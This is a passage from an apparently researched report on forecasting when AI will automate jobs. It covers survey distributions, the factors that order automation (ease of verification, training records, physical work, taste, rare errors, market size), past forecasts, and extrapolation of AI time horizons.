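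The choice of job also affects the size of the gap. People tend to ask about a job when AI has just started to do part of it well, so jobs in the news are more likely to be automated early. Metaculus, for example, chose occupations for its forecasts partly because the media had discussed them as at risk. It also looked for variety and included jobs that researchers consider hard to automate, but it favoured occupations that employ many people, which leaves out small and unusual ones. In the example with independent dates, a job with only a tenth of occupations ahead of it would be automatable in about 2029, 22 years before the last job, compared with 16 years for a typical job.

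Researchers can't easily correct for this by asking about the last job directly, because nobody knows which job it is. Epoch AI found that respondents to the 2022 survey of AI researchers suggested many different jobs. Some named jobs with close physical contact, such as nursing. Others named jobs that depend on status and charisma, such as politics, or on original and rigorous thought, such as philosophy and AI research. The last job will probably be automated later than a forecaster's best guess for any one of these, because it is whichever job takes longest to automate.

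### Korinek and Suh's model

The calculations so far assume that the dates follow a bell curve. Korinek and Suh's model shows how much depends on that assumption. They divide human work into very small tasks and order them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs. This order can differ greatly from how difficult people find the tasks. A machine needs almost no computation to add up a spreadsheet but a great deal to walk on two legs over rough ground.

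At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity and none above it. This threshold rises exponentially as computing improves. How soon machines can do every task depends on how tasks are distributed above the threshold, and Korinek and Suh consider two main possibilities.

If the distribution of task complexity is bounded, there is a most complex task that humans can do. The threshold passes it at a definite date, after which machines can do all work. In the simulations this takes 20 years in a baseline scenario and five in an aggressive one. Korinek and Suh chose these figures, rather than deriving them from the model, to match the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

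If task complexity has no upper limit, there are always tasks too complex for machines. Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution of task complexity, in which the share of tasks that machines can't do falls by the same percentage every year. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, that share starts at 39% and falls by 1% a year, so 14% of tasks are still left after a century. Machines can eventually do any given task in this scenario, but there is no date by which they can do all of them.

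In a fourth scenario, a mix of the two, AI quickly takes over a large share of work, perhaps most cognitive jobs. It learns some of the remaining tasks slowly, and people keep others for legal or cultural reasons. Forecasts of "soon" for a typical job and "never" for all jobs are then both correct.

Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, traces the choice between bounded and unbounded work to uncertainty about the nature of intelligence and the capabilities of the human brain. The main argument for a bound is that the brain is a physical object with finite computing capacity, so the work people can do must be finite too. This is a strong argument, and it makes it hard to defend on technical grounds the claim that some work will never be automated. But it gives no date, because a brain's ability to do a task shows only that some physical system can do it, not when engineers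 will find a way to build one.

The model also simplifies by using one threshold for all tasks, so machines never learn a complex task before a simpler one. Any surprise about the pace of progress therefore shifts the dates of all tasks, but by different amounts. If the threshold rose twice as fast, the time between any two tasks would halve. In the earlier formula, good news about AI in general brings every date forward by the same number of years, so the gap stays the same. Faster general progress could therefore bring the last job closer to the typical one than the formula implies.

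### How long is the tail?

The shape of the distribution matters most for the last few jobs. A distribution has a "fat tail" if very late dates are more common than on a bell curve. The surveys suggest which shape AI researchers have in mind. In the table below, the first three survey figures are the medians from Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The fourth is the median that Epoch AI gives for the last occupations in the 2022 survey. In that survey, truck drivers and retail salespeople had medians of about 10 years. The bell curve matches the survey's dates for 50% and 90%. The last column assumes that machines learn half of the remaining work every ten years. This is the same pattern as in Korinek and Suh's unbounded scenario, but much faster.

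| Work that machines can do | Survey median (years) | Bell curve (years) | Half of the remainder every ten years (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 25 | 25 | 33 |
| 99% | 50 | 37 | 66 |
| All of 830 occupations | About 80 | 47 | 102 |

The survey answers for 99% and for the last occupations fall between the two curves. The comparison is rough because the answers come from different people, and one survey asked about tasks while the other asked about occupations. Still, the respondents appear to expect a fatter tail than the bell curve has. With such a tail, a gap of many decades doesn't require an unusual view of any particular job. If there are 830 occupations and the number left halves every ten years, automating the last one takes about ten halvings, or about a century.

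In the original example, machines can do half of all occupations by 2035, nine years from now, and the last of the 830 by 2051. If after 2035 they instead learn half of the remaining occupations every nine years, the last one comes in about 2118. Both forecasts give the same date for the typical job, and what happens up to 2035 would do little to show which is right. A date for all jobs is therefore mostly a judgment about a few unusual jobs, for which the evidence is weakest.

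### New jobs and leftover jobs

The example also assumes a fixed list of 830 occupations, although people create new jobs as machines take over old ones. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine elements of old jobs. For example, writing instructions for AI systems was a new job, but people already knew how to decide what they wanted, draft a request, read the result and judge whether to try again. If this is right, a machine that could do every existing element could also do the new jobs, and new jobs would not delay the date for all work.

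The argument is weaker if combining the elements is difficult. Keeping track of the whole plan, for instance, may be one of the last things machines learn to do. New jobs similar to existing ones would barely matter, since even ten times as many occupations added only three years in the example. But people have a reason to create jobs where machines are weak, because employers still need workers there, and a steady supply of such jobs could keep postponing the last date. A question about "all occupations" leaves unclear whether future ones count. Gruetzemacher and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only about tasks that people were already paid to do.

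It is also unclear how much a few leftover jobs would matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put construction and extraction at 6.4 million workers, or 4.1% of employment, which implies about 156 million workers in total and an average of 188,000 per occupation. The 19 occupations left in 2045 in the example would employ about 2% of workers if they were of average size, but the share could be much larger if they included nursing. The date for all jobs would be the same either way, because it depends on when the last occupation is automated, regardless of how many people work in it.

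Korinek and Suh find that the critical point for wages can come well before machines can do everything. In their model, human labour earns more than machines as long as it is scarce. It stops being scarce when too many people compete for the remaining human tasks, and that point depends on how much capital, such as machines and computers, the economy has. With ten times as much capital as labour, labour loses its advantage once machines can do about 91% of all tasks. In one illustration, wages start to fall when machines can do about 83% of tasks, and they drop by about 85% even though people are still needed for some work.

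The tasks left in the tail can become important again later. In the mixed scenario, wages collapse during the initial burst of automation, but the economy keeps accumulating capital. After about nine years, capital is so abundant that labour is scarce again, and wages start to rise because machines still can't do those tasks.

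## What makes one job automatable before another?

The last job to become automatable comes much later than a typical one, whichever job it turns out to be. Putting particular jobs in order requires knowing what makes one automatable before another, and researchers have proposed six main factors. A job should become automatable early if people can easily check the results, if AI can learn from plentiful records of the work, and if the job requires neither physical action nor operating a computer screen. It should come later if it depends on taste or unwritten knowledge, or if a rare error does great harm. Market size may also matter, because AI companies have more reason to work on jobs that employ many well-paid people. In a rough test of these factors using forecasts made since 2013, ease of checking does best.

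### Cheap verification

Reinforcement learning has helped most with coding and mathematics because an AI's attempts are easy to score in those fields. A computer can test thousands of short programs in minutes, but an experienced lawyer has to read a legal argument to judge it, and a second lawyer may disagree.

Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) attributes AIs' success on these software engineering (SWE) tasks partly to training and partly to the AI's ability to use the same easy checks while it works. For example, an AI writing a program that converts documents from one format to another can collect a thousand documents, write a test for each, find that 140 fail, and repair the program until they pass. If it makes a bad decision early on, some tests fail and it can try something else. An AI editing a video has no such test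 for whether a joke works.

According to Greenblatt, this loop works only if a good set of tests is fairly easy to write, the tests are cheap to run, and the AI can improve the result a little at a time. Much ordinary software meets all three conditions. Programs that run on many computers at once or depend on clever algorithms are harder to build this way, because someone has to think through the whole design first.

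Greenblatt estimated in early 2026 that AI's 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on easily verified software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's test tasks. He had expected a factor of about four, and he considered a factor of well over 100 plausible. He put the horizon on such software tasks somewhere between a month and several years of human work, for publicly available models with a budget similar to a human's cost. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on easily verified software tasks than on typical work at an AI company.

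The estimates rest partly on Greenblatt's own trials, in which he ran Anthropic's models inside a program that divides work among several AI agents. He chose two software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years and spent an hour or two writing guidance. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In some respects, one result came close to or beat a large commercial product, but it lacked features and had bugs. The code was low quality, and Greenblatt sometimes had to remind the agents to keep going.

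He also gave the agents the hard AI research task of improving something that experts had already optimised well. The result was also easy to check, but the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Easy checking therefore helps most where many small improvements add up to a solution.

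Greenblatt did not say what the projects were, so others can't repeat the trials. But he points to a public example, a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer) that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. A compiler is well suited to this way of working because an AI can test it on many existing programs.

The ability to recover from mistakes may also explain why the horizon grew so quickly. An AI that can't notice its errors becomes less likely to succeed with every extra hour of work, but if it can find and fix them, a longer project mostly takes more time. Greenblatt argues that beyond some point, each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. He also argues that AI reaches that point sooner on easily verified tasks, because mistakes are easier to see.

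Greenblatt distinguishes three levels of checking. At the first level, the AI can easily check its own work. At the second, developers can score the work in training, but the AI can't check it. For instance, a developer could train an AI on old forecasting questions with known answers, but the AI couldn't look up the answer to a new one. At the third, even developers struggle to score the work. Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more between the first and second levels than between the second and third. If he is right, building better scoring systems for training would do less to automate a job like consulting than giving the AI a way to find its own mistakes.

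Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect slower social change than Greenblatt, also see this divide. Their 2026 paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It points out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results. In their own first open-ended evaluation, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. The gap could widen even while AI improves at both kinds of work, so it is better evidence about which kind will be automated first than about how long it will take to automate open-ended work.

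A task can be easy to check and still be hard to automate. Computer scientists know thousands of "NP-complete" problems, for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but nobody knows a quick method that always finds one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which AI agents were asked to copy a finished article into a newsletter website. The agents failed, even though anyone could see at a glance whether the text and footnotes had been copied. AI has also learned some skills early without an easy way to check the results. Translation is the most important example, and the likely explanation is the amount of text available.

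### Records of the work

With enough good examples, an AI can learn to imitate them without anyone scoring its attempts. Language models learned to write this way, from an enormous amount of text that people had already produced. A model can also learn to translate this way because people have published the same books, laws and news in many languages, even though no simple test shows whether a translation is both accurate and fluent.

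Records also help explain differences between technical jobs. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that software engineers far outnumber researchers and have published vast amounts of code on sites such as GitHub. AI companies can partly make up for a lack of records by paying people to create examples or having AI systems generate them, but this takes time and money.

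Most records show what people did but not how they decided to do it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that this is why AI is so uneven. They use "cognitive dark matter" to mean brain functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, such as judging how much one knows, learning throughout life, and understanding other people. A recording of an editor's screen would show every cut, but not the alternatives the editor considered or why a client's polite reply meant the client was unhappy. Mineault and colleagues add that current AI tests mostly cover abilities AI has already mastered, so a model could score highly and still lack these functions.

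Go is a counterexample, because a program can produce its own records by playing itself. Grace and colleagues told their survey respondents that AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, had probably played 100 million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The rules determine who wins, so every game gave the program a reliable score. Driving is an exception in the other direction, because companies can film as much of it as they like, but driverless trucks took much longer than many people expected.

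AI can therefore learn a job that has only easy checks, as in Go, or only records, as in translation. Jobs that have neither, such as negotiating in private or running a large organisation, should be the hardest to learn.

### Physical work and Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. People find it odd because they think of arithmetic as difficult and picking up a cup as easy. Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement had been evolving for a billion years, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

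Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used this explanation to predict an order of automation. The argument starts from the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections between cells. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less. Evolution therefore can't have written a person's skills into the genome in detail. It could only shape the brain's design and how it learns.

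Erdil then compares brains with AI. A brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the about 10⁹ seconds a person lives before turning 30. By the end of 2024, leading AI systems used at least that much computation and far more data. If people still do something better, their brains probably use better methods to learn it. Evolution had the time and pressure to perfect such methods only for skills that are both ancient and important for survival, above all seeing and moving.

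Erdil suggests a practical sign of how much evolution has optimised a skill. Nearly everyone walks about equally well, but the best mathematicians are far better than typical ones. If the best people are much better than the median person after the same amount of training, evolution has probably not optimised the skill much, and AI should learn it early. On this basis, Erdil expected the following work to become partly or fully automatable before other work:

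- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and scientific research, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- much of the remote work of senior managers, although Erdil expected people to keep the posts themselves for social and legal reasons

Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons came later in this order. Erdil did not treat all in-person work as difficult. Teachers and pharmacists usually meet people face to face, but their work requires no unusual dexterity.

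Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it can't predict what AI will learn next. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or hit songs. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, because the first is trivial and the second seems hopeless. That leaves tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, or the reverse, so whatever is hard for one appears to be easy for the other.

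This objection is strong against the popular version of the paradox, which holds that whatever people find hard is easy for machines. It is weaker against Erdil, who expects human and machine difficulty to be related and who named particular jobs in advance. But hit songs are a problem for Erdil's practical sign too, because the most successful songwriters are far ahead of typical ones, yet predicting a hit is still hard for everybody.

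Narayanan's other counterexample is computer vision. Seeing is as old as any skill, but AI became dramatically better at recognising objects in photographs in about 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. Narayanan suggests that a lack of ways to verify results may limit AI reasoning more than anything in biology does. A chess program gets immediate, accurate feedback on millions of games, but no AI can get that on millions of legal arguments.

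Mathematics and programming fit both explanations, because they are recent in evolutionary terms and their results are easy to check. Law and the choice of research topics are more informative, since they are recent but hard to check, and AI has been slower to master them. Object recognition is ancient, but researchers could score a program against labelled photographs, and AI learned it in the 2010s. These cases favour the explanation based on ease of checking over the one based on evolutionary age. Evolution may still explain why plumbing is difficult to automate, but a plumbing robot would also be hard to train, since each attempt takes real time and a failed one can cause water damage.

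AI systems have similar trouble operating a computer by looking at the screen, although this takes no physical skill beyond moving a pointer. METR found much shorter time horizons for such work, and Epoch AI calculates that a horizon of five hours on other tasks would correspond to about three minutes on these. In the newsletter test, Claude tried to read the article one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but invented the footnotes. However, the horizon for visual computer use has been doubling about as fast as the one for other tasks, so this weakness is more likely to delay the automation of office jobs than to prevent it.

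### Taste and unwritten context

Greenblatt uses "taste" and "judgment" for the ability to make good decisions when the answer isn't straightforward. In his trials with current models, poor taste was the biggest obstacle to automating small research projects. The agents made somewhat bad choices, or considered a result good when it wasn't. He could often compensate by making them do a project far more thoroughly than a person would, though this added a lot of low-value work.

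Greenblatt thinks AI's taste is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning improves taste only in the areas where developers apply it, and good taste in one area doesn't carry over well to another. In other areas, taste would then depend mostly on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Greenblatt guesses that pretraining advances two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole, though he thought it might speed up in 2026.

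Epoch AI's article describes a similar problem. Its author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article about the results of a forecasting survey run by another organisation, AI Digest. The first draft lacked graphs and omitted some of the survey questions it was supposed to discuss. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Claude had added graphs and links, but the prose was still stilted and contained many errors, so the author decided it would be easier to start again. Part of the difficulty was that Claude didn't know the author's preferences, which an experienced colleague would have learned over time.

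Context is less of an obstacle once somebody writes it down. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on realistic tasks from many occupations, which hundreds of experts helped prepare. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it, although AI's economic effects were still small. Writing a good brief is part of many jobs, and in GDPval people had already written the briefs. So the result suggests that AI can do a large share of professional work before it can do the whole job.

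Taste overlaps with verification, because developers could train AI to have good taste if someone could write a reliable test for it. But some tasks depend less on taste than they seem to. A history essay calls for judgment about what to include, but it only has to resemble other good essays to get a high grade, and models have read many of those.

### The cost of a rare error

An AI that usually succeeds may still be unsuitable for work in which one failure is a disaster. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years to decades, if the tasks were easy to verify and needed few new ideas. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, he expected that the tasks would have to be closer to hours or days long. An employer who needs that reliability could give the same AI only much smaller assignments.

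It also matters whether people can undo the error. A programmer can return to yesterday's version of the code. The newsletter test was more worrying, because ChatGPT's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its invented footnotes, to more than 10,000 subscribers. In medicine, the harm can be permanent. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

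Truck driving shows how long such concerns can delay automation. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) notes that the job looks easy to automate because it is mostly driving along a motorway on a known route. Self-driving cars attracted great excitement in the mid-2010s, but many driverless truck companies had failed by the early 2020s, and Paxton saw real "signs of life" only in 2026.

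One reason trucking is hard to automate is that, although it is easy to check whether a truck arrived, test drives provide very little evidence about rare accidents. If serious crashes happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So a company whose trucks had driven 500,000 miles without a serious crash could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one per 170,000 miles. To show with the same confidence that it was below one per 100 million miles, the trucks would need to drive about 300 million miles without a serious crash.

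Companies therefore rely on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence from many kinds of tests. Aurora Innovation began carrying freight without a human driver in Texas in 2025, and it completed a new safety case before introducing its second generation of trucks (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Its competitor Kodiak had completed 93% of the safety case for long-distance driving by September 2026 and still planned to start driverless service by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Kodiak*).

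Aurora's trucks have an advantage over human drivers because they don't need to rest. Their 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes about 15 hours, according to Jacobs in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. A human driver would have to stop after 11 hours at the wheel and rest for 10. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* reports that Aurora had passed 500,000 driverless miles by October 2026. But its trucks keep to fixed routes, and the industry expects to match the cost of human drivers only by 2028.

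The fleet is also small. In early December, the German investor report *Aurora Innovation Aktie* reported that Aurora had just over 20 driverless trucks built or in its fleet and planned to add 20 a week. Even at that rate, the company would probably end the year well short of the 200 it had planned. A logistics company has signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to 500 trucks.

Some obstacles had little to do with driving. A driver whose truck breaks down normally has to place warning triangles on the road, which an empty truck can't do, so Aurora needed a five-year federal exemption to use lights on the cab instead. Paccar, which makes some of the trucks, asked for an observer in the driver's seat, though Aurora said the request was not because of any safety or technical problem. The second generation no longer needs an observer, but in July Paccar and Volvo had not fully approved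 driving without one, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks in California in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the state's rules. The permits and the lawsuit affect when companies can use the trucks without changing what the trucks can do.

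Tasks where errors are serious are sometimes automated before tasks where they matter little. AI agents were failing to copy footnotes into an unpublished newsletter, a low-risk task, months after driverless trucks had started carrying freight. Narayanan also considers self-driving cars already much safer than human drivers. Companies spent years collecting evidence because the stakes were high, but the problem was still solvable.

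### The size of the market

AI companies have limited staff and computing power, so they have a reason to work first on the jobs that could bring in the most money. Epoch AI compares software engineering with writing in the United States, which has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000 and about 350,000 writing jobs with a median of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median salary gives roughly $226 billion a year for software engineering and $25 billion for writing. AI that codes better also helps these companies with their own work, which gives them another reason to start with software.

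Mathematics is an exception because it employs few people, yet AI has made some of its greatest advances there. AI companies value mathematics partly as a test of reasoning, and it is useful for training because its results are easy to check. Translation is also a small profession, and AI largely learned it as a by-product of learning language in general.

Money also can't remove a technical obstacle quickly. Jacobs reports that Aurora lost $816 million in 2025 on revenue of $3 million. Investors funded years of research because the freight market is so large, but self-driving trucks still came later than chatbots that could translate. Market size probably affects the order of automation most when two jobs are about equally hard to automate.

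### How the old forecasts have done

The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2023 gave dates for specific tasks and jobs, and some of those dates have passed. The table compares the dates they gave for an even chance with the situation in December 2026. The 2023 survey put each of its last four tasks more than ten years away.

| Task or job | Survey | Forecast | Situation in December 2026 | Result |
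|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | AI does this for widely spoken languages | About right |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 | Forecast too late |
| Truck driver | 2016 | 2027 | Driverless freight on fixed routes, not yet as cheap as human drivers | Close, perhaps slightly early |
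| Retail salesperson | 2016 | 2031 | People still do the job | Not yet due |
| Write a bestselling book | 2016 | 2049 | No clear test, since sales also depend on publicity | Not yet due |
| Surgeon | 2016 | 2053 | People still do the job | Not yet due |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2023 | After 2033 | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | Forecast much too late |
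| Prove and publish new theorems routinely | 2023 | After 2033 | AI produces major new results, often with human guidance | Probably too late |
| Write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept | 2023 | After 2033 | Experts rejected AI agents' papers in one 2026 evaluation | Unsettled |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | After 2033 | Electricians still do this | Not yet due |

The six forecasts from 2016 look accurate so far. Translation and school essays came first, as expected, and truck driving is next. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared between the surveys, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, so respondents had not underestimated AI across the board. The date for writing a bestselling book moved more than a decade earlier.

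The translation forecast was right about the task, but it did not predict when the whole occupation would be automated. It used a modest standard, that of someone who speaks both languages well but has no training as a translator. Translators also choose between defensible readings, match a client's terminology and take responsibility for the result. If a mistranslated dose in a medicine leaflet could harm a patient, someone who knows both languages has to check the text, which is part of a translator's job.

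The respondents' biggest error was about mathematics. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to take a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, and solve one "without more input from humans". The proof came only three years later. The survey set a stricter standard than finding a proof with the help of AI, but respondents clearly expected the ability to arrive much later than it did.

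The same respondents also put house wiring in the late group, although far more people could wire a house than solve a famous mathematics problem. Ranking the two tasks by how hard people find them would have put the wiring first, and so would ranking them by market size. But mathematics is easier to automate in two other respects, because its results are easier to check and it needs no physical work. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, while an electrician has to work inside a particular building, where a hidden fault can start a fire.

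Frey and Osborne's 2013 study, which put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, is harder to score. Its statistical model ranked 702 occupations by their risk of automation over the following one or two decades, a period that runs until about 2033. The model was trained on 70 occupations that a small group of economists and AI researchers labelled at a workshop in Oxford. They labelled only occupations they felt confident about, and marked 37 of the 70 as at risk.

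Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reports that the model correctly identified 81% of the occupations labelled at risk and 94% of the rest, so it disagreed with about 9 of the 70 labels. These figures measure how well the model reproduced the workshop participants' opinions, which no one could yet check for accuracy. Walsh gave the same 70 occupations to larger groups. The median AI expert marked 33 as at risk, the median robotics expert 29, and the median non-expert 37, the same number as at the workshop.

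Frey and Osborne also named three barriers to automation, which are easier to check against what has happened since. Complex perception and manipulation are still a serious barrier in work such as surgery and house wiring. Creativity has been a weaker barrier, because AI can now write, compose and produce new mathematics, though editors still reject some of the results. Social intelligence is hard to judge, because an AI can hold a pleasant conversation without being able to manage a team. Epoch AI notes that most rankings of this kind give no dates and don't distinguish between automating a whole job and automating part of it, so even an accurate ranking wouldn't show when a job will be automated.

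Ease of verification is the best-supported explanation. It explains why mathematics moved ahead of almost everything researchers had expected to come first, and why AI can build large programs but struggles to write a good research paper. For translation and essays, the explanation must also include plentiful records. The need for physical work is the next best explanation, although driving shows that machines can manage physical work when the movements are simple and the route is known. The severity of rare errors explains the slow progress in automating trucks better than it explains the overall order of automation. Taste is hard to separate from verification, and market size has clear exceptions among both large and small markets. These judgments rely on only a few milestones, most of which differ in several ways.

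Epoch AI argued in March 2025 that extending current trends is often more reliable than reasoning from such causes for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. For tasks that AI can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, so the availability of training data and the cost of scoring attempts are better guides. Software engineering is now in the first group, while most of a plumber's work is still in the second.

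## How can anyone put a date on a single job?

Forecasters estimate when AI will automate a single job in three main ways, which differ in how much they assume. The simplest is to give an AI some of the job's real tasks and see how it does. This assumes very little, but it shows only what AI can do now, so forecasters still have to use judgment to choose a date. They can also extend a measured trend, such as the time horizon, until it reaches the level they think the job requires, or build a model of AI progress as a whole and calculate the date from it. Software engineering is the best job for comparing these methods because researchers have measured it more than any other. Most of the dates forecasters gave for it in 2026 fall between 2027 and 2030.

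### Trying the work

The failed newsletter article and the invented footnotes came from a test of this kind, which Epoch AI published in February 2026. One of its writers picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each one. A task counted as done only if the writer would have used the result. The writer then estimated when AI would succeed at each task on its first try, though the article was allowed two rounds of comments.

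| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article | Readable, but with so many small errors that the author preferred to start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish an article on two websites | The agent copied the main text to one site and invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

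The web interface belonged to GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, which has more than 40 adjustable settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had access to the published paper, the original site, and a list of the graphs to include. It quickly produced a site that looked good, but many of the predictions were far from the real model's, and users couldn't compare different settings. The author thought the task would take a person who knew the paper several days.

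The author could use a trend to forecast a date for the interface. AI's time horizon was then about six hours and seemed likely to reach about a day by the end of 2026, still short of several days. The author had no trend to extend for the article, so they relied on intuition. AI was getting better at graphs and data analysis, which had caused many of the problems, but its writing seemed likely to improve more slowly than its code. The author therefore gave the article a later date than the interface, despite finding the article much easier.

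Publishing an article takes a person about two hours, most of it spent copying and formatting. Epoch AI put AI's time horizon for work on a screen at perhaps three minutes, doubling about twice a year. Going from three minutes to two hours takes 5.3 doublings, or a little over two and a half years. That would put the date in autumn 2028, not far from the author's estimate.

The last of the three dates is early 2029, when AI would still have only a 50% chance of being able to write the article, and probably a lower chance of being able to do all three tasks. The author expected to keep the job for a handful of years after that. The tasks were only a sample of the work, and the author had not tried to pick the hardest ones. People also spend more time on other tasks when AI takes over one. For example, Epoch AI's staff write questions before podcast interviews. If Claude learned to write better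 ones, someone would still have to follow the conversation and think of good follow-up questions on the spot.

This kind of test is easy to repeat, and the author urged economists, lawyers and mathematicians to try it on their own work. But the result depends on one person's standards and skill with AI, and it goes out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the failed article, is now a year old.

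Two later tests drew on the work of more people. In November 2026, METR reported that it had asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its researchers' job. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI estimated how often agents finished real research assignments inside the company without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. Because OpenAI repeated its measurements, they also show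 how quickly agents are improving at the job, which a single trial can't.

### Extending the time horizon

METR has tracked its time horizon for longer than OpenAI has tracked these assignments. By May 2026, models had outgrown the existing tests, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used new and much longer tasks. They found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues, the wait for a longer horizon is:

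doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current horizon. Reaching a horizon that long takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months. The table compares this with the older seven-month doubling time, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) confirmed for 2019 to 2025.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
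|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months (January 2027) | 4 months (March 2027) |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

Over short periods, this method has worked fairly well. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra extended the trend and guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it exceeding 40 hours. A month later, a new model reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her guess had been too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

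A single measurement can still be far off. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for one model. The ends of that range are 3.7 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the current rate.

Some doublings in the length of tasks AI can complete may also be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth came from this easy range, and nobody knows whether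 difficulty levels off again, or rises more steeply, among tasks that take months.

The larger problem is that an AI with a one-month horizon would still fail at half of the tasks that take a person a month, which is too often to hold a software engineer's job. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

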